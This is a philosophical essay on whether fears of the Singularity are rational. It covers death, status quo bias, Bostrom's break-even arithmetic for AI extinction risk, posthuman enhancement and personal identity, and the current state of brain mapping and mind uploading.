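The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought it was a mistake to fear death. He argued that being dead never harms anyone, because it begins only when we stop existing. It is therefore foolish, he thought, to be distressed in advance by something that will not hurt when it comes. If he is right, people have no reason to fear for themselves that an AI will kill everyone painlessly in their sleep, however likely that is. His argument does not apply to the fear of a painful death, or of living through the collapse that might precede it.

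Thomas Nagel replied in his 1970 essay *Death* that death is bad because of what it takes away. He imagines an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. The man has everything he now wants and does not mind his condition, yet most of us think something terrible has happened to him. To see why, we have to compare his life with the one he would otherwise have had. Death can be a misfortune in the same way, even though the dead person never feels the loss.

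An Epicurean can object that the injured man still exists to suffer the misfortune, whereas a dead person does not. Nagel answers that the victim is the person who was alive, and that a misfortune need not happen at a particular moment. I find this convincing for ordinary deaths, since otherwise we would have no reason to regret, for the victim's sake, that someone died at twenty instead of eighty.

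Nagel's account also applies to a transition that succeeds. Suppose that enhancement left a woman delighted with her new life but indifferent to her children. Her contentment would not prove that she had lost nothing, just as the contentment of the man with the brain injury does not. But the account gives no reason to fear on behalf of people who never come to exist. If humans stop having children and die of old age, nobody loses years that they would have had. Someone who fears that future must care about something besides the lifespans of individuals, such as the survival of a culture or a family line.

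A person who measures death by what it takes away can also become less willing to stay as she is. If a successful Singularity would have given her a thousand years of life, dying at eighty because nobody built it deprives her of more than nine hundred. Nagel suspected that if more life would always be good for us, a bad end may await everyone.

### Fear of change and the Reversal Test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias, an unjustified preference for how things already are. If someone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad also thinks that lowering it would be bad, she is claiming that the present level is better than the levels on either side, and she should explain why. If she can't, we have some reason to suspect that she prefers the present level only because it is the present one.

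A treatment that doubled the human lifespan would raise world life expectancy from about 73 years to about 146. Critics might object that people would get bored, that the old would hold on to jobs and power, or that the planet would become too crowded. Cutting life expectancy to 36 would reduce all three problems, but almost nobody would want that. The critics therefore need to explain why living longer stops being worth these problems at roughly the age when people already die.

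World life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, when it was only a little over thirty, and very few people would like to reverse that. This makes her position harder to defend, although the comparison is imperfect because much of the gain came from saving children, not from making old people live longer.

Bostrom and Ord also propose a double version of the test. In it, a pollutant is about to halve everyone's lifespan, and doctors prevent this with a permanent treatment that exactly cancels its effect. Years later the pollutant clears, and people start living twice as long as before. If we would not put the pollutant back, then we were probably not objecting to long lives themselves.

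The test puts the burden of proof on people who oppose a change, and sometimes they can meet it. For example, our body temperature is close to ideal for us because natural selection has tuned our chemistry to it. Selection has not tuned our lifespan for our benefit, since it favours whatever leaves the most descendants. Bostrom and Ord also accept that a change may cost too much or be too risky, even if its result would be better.

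This last concession matters a lot for the Singularity because a world run by superintelligence may offer no second attempt, whereas a longer lifespan can arrive in stages and doctors can withdraw a treatment that makes people miserable. The test also works best on a single quantity that can go up or down, and neither uploading everyone's mind nor replacing humanity with machines has an obvious opposite. A person could pass the test on lifespan, intelligence and health and still object to a future that changed all three along with her body, her family and her form of government. Finally, some people value a particular thing because it already exists and they are attached to it. Someone may refuse to exchange her old dog for a slightly better one without believing that her dog's qualities are optimal.

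### What nobody can imagine

L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* raises a difficulty for hope as well as fear. Some experiences teach us something we could not have learned any other way, as a person can't know what a durian tastes like until she eats one. Some also change what we care about most. Paul calls an experience that does both transformative. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted and say they love it, but they can't explain what it is like, and you suspect that becoming vampires changed what they enjoy.

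People often choose between futures by imagining which would feel better. Paul argues that this method fails for transformative choices, because we can't imagine the new life accurately and don't know whether to judge it by our present preferences or our later ones. Becoming posthuman would be an extreme case. Kurzweil imagines minds that think much faster and download knowledge, but he has no more idea than his critics what having such a mind would be like. No posthumans exist yet, so we can't ask them whether they are glad they changed.

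One reply is that much of what we care about does not depend on how a life feels from the inside. Without knowing what it is like to be posthuman, a woman can still have good reasons to want to recognize her daughter, keep her promises and remain free to refuse the next alteration. If a proposed enhancement would make her forget her daughter, she can fear it for that reason alone.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests treating the value of the unknown life as one more uncertainty. Suppose an ordinary life is worth 50 on some scale, and a posthuman life is equally likely to be worth 0, 50 or 200. The posthuman life is then worth about 83 on average, so a person who cared only about averages should accept it. Ignorance therefore doesn't make rational choice impossible. But the answer depends on the three numbers, and it is hard to say where they could come from. If the best case were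 worth 80 instead of 200, the average would fall to about 43 and the same person should refuse.

Paul's argument therefore weakens any fear or hope that depends on a vivid picture of posthuman life. It barely weakens a fear of losing something particular, and it doesn't at all weaken a fear that the machines will kill us, because we can know that we would lose our lives even if we don't know what posthuman life is like.

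### Whether being afraid helps

Fear is useful when it leads people to reduce the danger. Christiano wants companies to slow down until they have the security and oversight to stop later if necessary, and many of his colleagues seem ready for something like this. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

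Others think the fear does damage. Marcus says a constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse. LeCun believes the warnings frighten the public needlessly, and he is more worried that large companies will shape the rules to protect themselves from new competitors. They may do so, but Big Technology points out that the warnings have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses, which could hurt the same companies as they try to raise money. Companies are less likely to welcome a halt to their own work than rules that burden their rivals.

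Worrying about the Singularity may do a little good if a person can vote, protest or change jobs in response. But for someone who can do nothing about AI, worry will only spoil some of the years she has left. Epicurus's advice not to fear death is good advice for her, even if he was wrong that death is not bad for us.

### The mortality baseline

Fear of the Singularity can be rational without settling what to do about it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the fact that everyone alive is already going to die. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill them and reverse ageing. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio has compared the race to build superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Max More made a similar point in 2000 when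 he called death from ageing a "serial extinction", but Bostrom works out how much risk the argument would justify.

Let *L*(without) be the number of years a person can expect to live if nobody builds superintelligence, and *L*(with) the number if somebody builds it and it goes well. Let *p* be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it raises her life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × *L*(with) > *L*(without),

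so the break-even risk is

*p* = 1 − *L*(without) / *L*(with).

Comparing 40 years with 1,000 gives 1 − 40/1,000, or 96%. Bostrom gets 97% by using 1,400 years, the average lifespan if people kept the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old. Even with Soares's pessimism, the gamble might not be a bad one on these terms.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends heavily on what we count. The table keeps the 40 and 1,000 years fixed and changes one other assumption at a time.

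| Assumption | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 96% |
| Value rises with the square root of the years lived | 80% |
| Each year counts 3% less than the year before | 44% |
| Only the next 60 years count | 33% |
| There is one chance in ten that the long-lived person is you | 60% |
| 100 billion later people count too | 50% |
| A trillion later people count too | 9% |

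Most people do not value years equally. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. If value rises with the square root of the years, 1,000 years are worth five times as much as 40, not twenty-five times, and the break-even risk drops to 80%. A discount of 3% a year, Bostrom's middle rate, would by itself lower the break-even risk to about 44%, because with constant death rates 40 expected years would count as about 18 and 1,000 as about 32. But Bostrom adds that life after superintelligence might also be better. If it were twice as good, the break-even risk with the discount would rise to 72%.

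Some people think a life can be full, so that extra years past a certain point add nothing. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and suspects it comes from how old age feels now, with its pain and loneliness. In one study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Bostrom is probably right that most people would want more years if they were healthy, though it is less clear that they would want their nine-hundredth year as much as their ninetieth.

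The calculation also assumes that you are the one who lives on. If a person thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the being who wakes up after the transition would be her, the 1,000 years shrink to an expected 100. Even if she survives, she may change steadily and have less and less reason to care about her later self. Vinge doubted that a mind that had grown for long enough would feel much kinship with its original self. If her ties to her later self weaken by 3% a year, the arithmetic is the same as for the discount, and the break-even risk is again 44%.

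Counting later generations changes the break-even risk the most. The eight billion people now alive would gain 960 years each, or about 7.7 trillion years in total. Suppose that 100 billion more people would be born in the future and live 75 years each, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. Extinction would deprive them of 7.5 trillion years, which lowers the break-even risk to about 50%. With a trillion later people it is 9%, and with ten trillion about 1%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher one. This argument will not persuade someone who feels no obligation to people who may never exist, though she might still care whether her grandchildren have children.

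Bostrom deliberately leaves out later generations. In his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he originally planned to analyse the question from their perspective too, and that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. One reader complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people will quote it in support of moving faster anyway. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, but that it may be one part of a better view. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it means nobody should quote the 97% as an acceptable level of risk.

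There is another reason not to accept the gamble. Bostrom notes that *p*, the probability of catastrophe, could also stand for the share of people who die. An AI that was certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and gave the rest 1,400 years would then also roughly break even, though most of us would call that a massacre. A surgical patient takes the risk for herself, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence takes it for billions of people who have not agreed. One of them, the mathematician Olle Häggström, finds the case for acceleration abhorrent, and he writes in *Full speed ahead* that at 58 he is worried about not living to 65 because of AI.

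A yes-or-no choice also leaves out the possibility of waiting. In Bostrom's fuller models, the danger falls as researchers make AI safer, while people go on dying of other things. Delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk of extinction by more than the share of people who die in the meantime. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% now and falls by a tenth every year, so that waiting one year removes about one percentage point. If 2.5% of people die each year, as Bostrom assumes, it is best to launch at once.

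But that rate would mean 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. The average person may well have forty years left, but people are much more likely to die near the end of that time than at the beginning. With the actual death rate, waiting is better in this example, at least for the first few years. For a healthy twenty-year-old, who loses only a 0.07% chance of survival by waiting a year, it is better for much longer. An eighty-year-old, who has about a one in twenty chance of dying within the year, would still do best with an immediate launch. Bostrom accepts that the old and sick have an interest in a faster launch than the young and healthy do.

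His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that companies should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. He argues for pausing then because companies can learn most about the system's safety by studying the system itself. He also lists ways an earlier pause might backfire, such as driving the work into secret military projects or hardening into a permanent ban. Christiano doubts that companies could carry out the late pause safely. He told Dwarkesh Patel that if they built a very powerful AI and then held it back, there is a good chance that someone would steal it or that it would leak. Whoever obtained it might then deploy it without pausing.

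## Enhancement beyond the human

If no machine kills a person and doctors improve her body and mind for centuries, she might flourish, or someone else might take her place so gradually that nobody notices. If she is replaced, a thousand extra years of life are worth little to her.

### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that a posthuman could flourish. He considers three capacities that could make someone posthuman if technology enhanced them enough. Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive. Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as an ear for music or a sense of humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and respond appropriately to events and other people.

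Bostrom claims that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, though he accepts that others would be wretched. He also claims that it could be good for most people now alive to *become* posthuman, which does not automatically follow from the first claim. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, even by Bloggs's standards, but Bloggs might not survive being turned into Haydn.

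To show that posthuman lives could be good, Bostrom relies on people who already have more of some capacity than most of us. Old people usually want to go on living, and they know better than the young what old age is like. He gives less weight to what people say in surveys. In one, only 27% of respondents wanted to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said it would be worth living that long even if they had to watch their diet, exercise, and avoid smoking, alcohol and stress. Bostrom suspects that the second question felt more like a real choice. People may also have inferred from it that they would still be healthy at 100.

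Bostrom makes a similar argument about cognition. An extra $100 means less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but gifted musicians seem at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music. Bostrom thinks this would be true even if they were alone in a cell for life, with instruments but no audience. If more ability keeps being worth having throughout the human range, it would be odd if it stopped being worth having exactly where that range ends. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and that some people may have become gifted because they cared more to begin with. A musician may also want to play a little better without having any view on whether she wants a mind far beyond hers.

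Bostrom also argues from our ignorance of posthuman lives. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley, until a sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and a sea. The tribe could reasonably expect to find valuable things there, and the range of possible posthuman lives is likewise much larger than the range of human ones. But a larger range also includes more bad lives, so its size is little help in deciding which to pursue. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, goes further and calls posthumanity an unintelligible concept with no moral force. This claim seems too strong for healthspan, since we understand well enough what it would mean to be healthy at 170, but it is more plausible for emotions that no human brain can have.

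*Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) appeals to the imagination instead. Its narrator, a possible future self, asks a human of today to remember the best moment of her life. The narrator says that moment resembles the future self's ordinary existence no more than the word "sun" in yellow ink resembles the sun. The narrator urges her to secure her life against ageing and disease, expand her mind and raise her well-being, and promises that she will never have to jump off a precipice.

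Paul's work on transformative experience gives us reason to distrust such pictures. The letter also assumes an answer to the Bloggs problem, because its writer claims to be a later phase of the reader, "like the flower that follows the seed". Yet the writer has read all our libraries in an instant and has experienced human life in slums, palaces and factories. The reader's own eighty years would be a tiny part of what the writer remembers.

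### How much of the person remains

Bostrom answers the Bloggs problem by pointing out that Bloggs would have to lose all his memories, goals and skills and his whole personality to become Haydn, whereas a person could become posthuman and keep many of hers. How much she has to keep depends on what we care about in survival. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two relations that might matter.

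Psychological connectedness is the number and strength of direct links, such as memories, intentions and traits, between a person at two times. A woman of fifty who remembers her wedding at twenty-five, and still means to write the book she was planning then, has direct links to her younger self. Psychological continuity is an unbroken chain of overlapping strong connections, which can hold even when there are no direct links between its two ends. An old man may remember nothing about being six, but he remembers being forty, at forty he remembered being twenty, and at twenty he remembered being six.

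Parfit counts the connection between a person on one day and the next as strong if at least half as many direct psychological links hold as hold over a day in nearly every actual person's life. An overnight upgrade that left 90% of a woman's links in place would easily meet this standard.

Suppose she has many such upgrades, each keeping 90% of what the last one left of the original. After two upgrades, 81% of her remains. After seven, 48% remains, and after twenty-two, just under 10% (0.9^22). No single step looks like death, and the chain of strong connections never breaks. She has therefore survived by the standard of continuity, though hardly anything of her is left by the standard of connectedness. If a surgeon had removed the same 90% in one operation, most of us would say he had destroyed her.

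Nobody knows how to count memories and traits like this, so the percentages are only an illustration. They also apply only if every part of her is equally at risk. If her doctors could protect 40% of her, perhaps her love for her family and her most important memories, and only the other 60% shrank by a tenth with each upgrade, about 46% would remain after twenty-two upgrades, and the total would never fall below 40% however many more she had. Which parts of her the upgrades preserve may therefore matter more than how many upgrades she has.

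Ordinary ageing has the same effect. If a person's links to her earlier self weaken by 3% a year, less than a tenth of them remain after seventy-six years. A woman of eighty-six would then have little in common with the girl she was at ten, but we do not say that the girl has died. Someone who had one upgrade a year, each preserving 90% of those links, would change as much in twenty-two years. If the upgrades came once a decade and she stopped changing in other ways, it would take 220 years, so she would change more slowly than people do now.

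The bioethicist Walter Glannon argued that a lifespan of 200 years or more would be undesirable because memories and plans could not link stages of life so far apart. He held that a person has no self-interested reason to care about a later stage of life if she will not remember her present self then and none of her present plans extend to it. Bostrom replies that people can have projects that would take centuries, that the old often remember their early adulthood well, and that better memory would remove much of the problem. He adds that Glannon's view would also make it undesirable for a small child to grow up. Bostrom is right, because weak links may be a reason for a person to care less about what happens to her at 200, but they are no reason to die at 80, which would not preserve her 80-year-old self either.

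### Vinge's outgrown self

Memories can also become insignificant without being lost. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that a mind whose capacity never changed would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To live indefinitely, a mind would have to grow. It would still be everything it originally was, but it would also be so much more that Vinge doubted it would feel much kinship with its original self.

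In *Singular Visionary*, Kelly (1995) recorded Vinge's comparison of a person's essence to a thimbleful of indigo dye. If you pour the dye into a bathtub, the water is still blue. In a swimming pool you can see a trace of it, and in the Atlantic Ocean you can see nothing, though all the dye is still there. If a mind kept everything it had and doubled in size with each upgrade, the original would make up about one part in four million after twenty-two upgrades.

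Whether this matters depends on what the original part still does. A grandmother has far more memories than she had as a young mother, but she doesn't love her first child less because that child's birth is a smaller share of them. If her love still determines how she spends her days, it makes little difference how much else she knows. Vinge worries that in a mind a million times larger, the original part would have no effect on what the mind does.

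Kelly objected that such growth sounded like birth rather than death, and Vinge replied that it would still be the end of Kevin Kelly. Kelly then asked whether a zygote dies to become him, and Vinge answered with the image of the dye. The comparison with birth is less comforting than it sounds, because Kelly had memories, plans and people he loved, while a zygote has nothing it cares about that it could lose by growing.

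### The comparison with growing up

Bostrom compares becoming posthuman to growing up. An adult has much greater mental powers than she had as an infant, though she has lost a few, such as the ability to learn a new language without an accent. If we define identity loosely enough for her to be the same person as the infant, she could also survive becoming posthuman, provided that the change is no deeper than growing up. On a stricter definition, becoming posthuman may destroy her identity, but so did growing up, and nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up. Bostrom adds that if people usually matured into posthumans, we would see it as a misfortune when somebody failed to.

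This shows that a great change to someone's mind is not always a loss. A change of the same size could still be harmful, because we also care about its direction. If people usually turned into contented infants at fifty, we might come to regard that as normal too, but it would not be good for them. An infant also has few projects or relationships to lose, and never growing up would be a serious disability, but a healthy adult who refuses enhancement can carry on with a life she already values, at least until she grows old.

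Bostrom's argument doesn't depend only on the comparison. He lists seven conditions that would make it easier to believe that a person had survived:

- the change adds or strengthens capacities without sacrificing old ones;
- it happens gradually, over a long time;
- she chooses each step freely and competently;
- she can still use her old capacities from time to time;
- she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires;
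- she keeps many of her relationships;
- the change fits the story she tells about her own life.

He does not think all seven are necessary, and says we should not be stricter about technology than about emigration, a new career or a religious conversion. The condition against sacrificing old capacities would prevent the losses in the 90% example but not the dilution that worried Vinge. Using the old capacities and keeping old relationships would help with dilution. Gradual change prevents neither, as the twenty-two upgrades show, though it gives people time to notice and stop. Free choice may be hard to secure if everyone who refuses an upgrade loses their job to someone who accepted it.

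### Agar on species-relative value

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that we should refuse radical enhancement, which takes abilities far beyond the present human range, even if it works. He approves of moderate enhancement, which improves abilities to levels within or close to that range. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, reports that Agar's yardsticks in *Humanity's End* (2010) include Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's running and Jeanne Calment's 122-year life. A review of Agar's later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, mentions two of his examples of radical enhancement, living for a thousand years and running a marathon in fifteen minutes.

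Agar accepts "species relativism", the view that experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. He therefore wants us to judge enhancements by human standards, not by how much they increase a capacity. He argues, roughly, that people should act on their present values, which are attached to human experiences, relationships and achievements. Radical enhancement would probably turn a person into a being for whom many of these things no longer had value, so by her present values she should refuse it.

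An enhancement that let someone run a marathon in fifteen minutes, averaging almost 170 kilometres an hour, would be a huge improvement if we measured only speed. But some runners also value training with others and meeting a hard goal. A woman might train with her sister on Sundays and be proud of having finished a marathon in four hours. With this enhancement, she would no longer have anyone to train with, and finishing in four hours would mean nothing to her.

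In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar writes that there is nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman, or about being a chimpanzee, but that given his particular values it would be a mistake for him to become either. Someone could therefore accept everything Bostrom says about how good posthuman lives might be and still agree with Agar.

Bostrom discusses a related objection, that it would not be good for a clover to turn into a rhododendron, however splendid rhododendrons are. He replies that a clover does well by being a good clover, but what is good for a person depends partly on what she is interested in, or would be under certain conditions. Her current need for sleep is a reason to sleep, but not a reason to remain a creature that needs it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that our species fixes what is good for us. It works less well against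 Agar if his case rests on what people care about, because a woman's love for her sister, unlike her need for sleep, gives her a reason to want it to continue.

Blackford doubts that the idea of a species adds much to Agar's argument. Agar defines humans as members of *Homo sapiens*, a population whose members can interbreed, and thinks radical enhancement would probably create barriers to reproduction. Blackford replies that these barriers would be mainly psychological. Ageless people might marry one another, much as the rich of Hollywood do, without separating completely from everyone else. Some of Agar's main worries about very long lives, such as people becoming terrified of death or drifting away from those they love, could come true even if everyone remained *Homo sapiens*.

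Blackford also finds few values that all humans share, and suspects that a fuller list might include a desire to escape our limits. He suggests that Agar would do better to appeal to the values he shares with his readers. That seems right, but it makes the argument more personal. It gives the Sunday runner a reason to refuse enhancement, but may give none to a solitary mathematician who would trade almost anything for a better mind.

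### Whether values can come along

Transhumanists can reply that people would keep their values after enhancement. Bostrom points out that someone who learns to appreciate Schoenberg may still delight in folk songs, and that we could fulfil most of our commitments better if we had more ability and time. But he accepts that becoming posthuman may be bad overall for some people, such as a man devoted to his wife when one of her deepest wishes is that he stay human.

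In *Book review*, Bronstein (2010) agrees with Agar that we have no evidence that posthumans would share our values. She notes that we are related to chimpanzees, but few of us take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because no human started life as a chimpanzee and tried to keep loving grooming. An enhanced person would remember what she used to love, and her doctors could try to preserve her attachment to it. But she might remember loving someone without still loving them, and nobody knows whether such an attachment would survive a thousandfold increase in intelligence.

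Bostrom and Agar are partly answering different questions. Bostrom argues that becoming posthuman *could* be very good for most people, and sets aside the risks, costs and social effects. Agar, who also makes a separate argument against uploading in the form of a wager, thinks that advocates of radical enhancement have to show that the outcomes they favour are very probable. Both could be right, because a future in which people keep what they love may well be possible, and we may still have too little reason to expect it.

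Another reply is that the change can be slow and voluntary. Blackford wants people to reach radical enhancement only through moderate enhancement, with pauses to take stock. The pauses would help, because people could stop if the early results were bad. But the person who takes stock has already changed by then. In the 90% example, the woman who approves the twenty-second upgrade shares only about 11% with the woman who approved the first. If the upgrades have made her care less about her sister, she won't count that as a reason to stop.

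Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who wants to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it, but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he begs her. A woman considering enhancement could similarly write down, before the first upgrade, what she would hate to lose, and let an unenhanced friend veto any later step that threatened it. However, her friend might also block a wise change of mind.

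The third reply is that children also outgrow their tastes and are no worse off for it. A six-year-old who can't imagine caring about anything more than trains probably won't miss them at thirty. Blackford thinks most of us value some openness to change, even in our values. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard between aspiration, in which a person tries to grow into a role she partly understands, and adventure, in which she sets out without knowing what she will become. Medical students can watch doctors and children can watch adults, but the first radically enhanced people would have nobody to watch, so enhancement would be a risky adventure for them.

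We also care more about some things a child might outgrow than others. We are not troubled when a boy loses interest in trains, but we would be horrified if growing up regularly made children indifferent to their parents. The comparison with childhood can therefore reassure someone who fears losing her taste in music much more than it can reassure someone who fears losing her love for her daughter.

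### The Makropulos argument

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a person would not want to live forever even if she kept her character. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has taken an elixir of life and has been forty-two for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened, and she has become bored, cold and indifferent. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

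Williams distinguished desires that depend on being alive, such as wanting dinner, from "categorical" desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to bring up her children or finish a book. He thought an endless life would be worth wanting only if the person living it were me and the life suited the aims I have now. If my character stays the same, I will eventually exhaust my categorical desires and be bored. If it keeps changing so that new desires replace them, it is unclear why I should now want that later life. Vinge's choice between the tape loop and the outgrown self is much the same dilemma.

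Richard Momeyer, as Blackford reports, replies that Williams makes boredom look more certain than it is. He argues that the world is so large and varied that we need never run out of new experiences. Repetition does not always bore us either, because some desires, such as those for food and sex, renew themselves, and we should not assume they would weaken in people who stayed young. The point about food does not fully answer Williams, since hunger is a reason to eat if you are alive but not obviously a reason to stay alive. Curiosity is a better answer, because someone who wants to understand the world has a reason to go on living, and each discovery tends to raise new questions.

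Even if Williams is right about boredom, it is a weak reason to refuse a longer life. Nobody knows whether Beethoven or Goethe, had they stayed healthy until today, would have kept growing as artists or, as Bostrom puts it, become "rigid old grumps" who talked only about the achievements of their youth. Bostrom also notes that someone who can live for a thousand years can stop at any age she likes. But that doesn't help a person who would keep changing instead of getting bored. Elina Makropulos knew she had had enough, but a woman who slowly stopped caring about everyone she once loved might be happy and never want to stop.

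## Mind uploading as survival or death

Even extensive enhancement can leave a person with the brain she was born with. Uploading replaces that brain with a program, and most versions destroy the original. A person who survives this might live for as long as somebody keeps the computers running. But if the upload is only a copy, the procedure kills everyone who tries it, even though the copies will tell their families that they survived.

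### From a brain to a program

The usual procedure has four steps. Technicians first preserve the brain by freezing it or soaking it in chemicals that hold its fine structure. They then scan it, currently by cutting it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photographing each slice with an electron microscope, and using software to trace every nerve fibre from one slice to the next. Next, they build a model from the result, adding rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs. Finally, they run the model on a computer and connect it to a robot or a simulated body so it can sense and act.

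In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his 2010 paper on the Singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers calls this destructive uploading and describes two alternatives. In gradual uploading, tiny robots enter the living brain. Each attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it and takes its place, perhaps sending the processing to a computer by radio. The robots repeat this until they have replaced every neuron. Moravec's robot surgeon works in much the same way, simulating and removing the brain layer by layer while the patient talks. In non-destructive uploading, a scanner reads the brain from outside in enough detail to copy it, leaving the person unharmed. Chalmers did not expect such a scanner soon.

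An upload also has to reproduce the causes of a person's behavior, not just the behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a simulation if it only matches what a brain does, and an emulation if it does so through the same internal causes. A chatbot trained on a woman's diary might write just like her. But it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it was gone. The chatbot might comfort her family, but she could not hope to survive through it.

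### Which brains researchers have mapped

In September 2026 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, and modelling a human brain as still out of reach. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many as the fly map.

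The table shows how far the work has got in five species, mostly as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What models have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | Reproduced basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Over 166,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Predicted responses in feeding and grooming |
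| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, map not fully checked | Predicted activity in a circuit that controls the eyes |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Run as cortical circuits with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 16,000 cells | Run at nearly full scale to test hardware, without a real wiring map |

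The human sample is about 0.00007% of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of the sample's neurons. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first roundworm to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the neurons of one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and they are harder to trace than a fish's.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fly. Its video shows a virtual insect that walks, cleans its head, finds food and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, gave it "91% behavior accuracy". According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, this figure comes from an earlier model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, in which every neuron simply charges up, fires and resets.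 They switched on the model's sugar-tasting neurons, followed the activity to a neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, and tested predictions of this kind on living flies. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct, but they concerned only feeding and antenna grooming.

Eon's map also ends at the neurons that drive the muscles, so its engineers had to invent the link from there to the simulated legs. According to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the body model already contained routines for walking and grooming, and the brain model only switched them on. A University of Washington team then showed that a realistic walk proves little. When they connected a roundworm's wiring to a simulated fly body through a small network trained on real fly movements, the body also walked.

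Later preprints cover the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, as well as the brain. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) derives behaviour from the wiring without training the model. *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that reflexes still work when engineered actuators move the body, but that coordination needs stand-ins.

A wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is, how it changes with learning, or how chemicals such as dopamine change the way the circuit behaves. Researchers can learn some of this by recording living brains, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and in mice the most so far is about 1%. Researchers also don't know which details an emulation needs. Hormones, individual proteins and the brain's non-neuronal cells might all matter.

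These gaps are a bigger problem for a person who wants to survive than for a scientist. A model of a typical human brain could help test drugs, but no one could expect to survive through it. The Carboncopies Foundation therefore asks whether an upload carries the memories of one individual. A good test would be to train a fly to avoid a smell, then check whether its upload avoids the smell while the upload of an untrained fly does not.

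Estimates of when this might be possible vary widely. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, reports that mapping a mouse brain may take another 10 to 15 years. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a co-author of the 2025 report argues that new methods could map one in about five years for $100 million. He expects a human emulation within a few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. AI could shorten this considerably, since software already does most of the neuron tracing, but researchers would still need to measure living brains.

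### Whether an upload would be conscious

An upload that behaved exactly like a person might still have no experiences, in which case nobody would have survived. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely. He considers what would happen to a patient's consciousness if robots replaced her neurons one by one with artificial parts that responded to inputs exactly as the neurons had.

Her consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or a small part of one, would turn a fully conscious person into something with no experience, which is very hard to believe. If it faded, she might at some stage see only in black and white. But because every new part did exactly what the old one did, she would go on admiring red sunsets and sincerely believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a mind in perfect working order could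 be so wrong about its own experience. He concludes that consciousness would stay throughout, so a complete upload would be conscious too.

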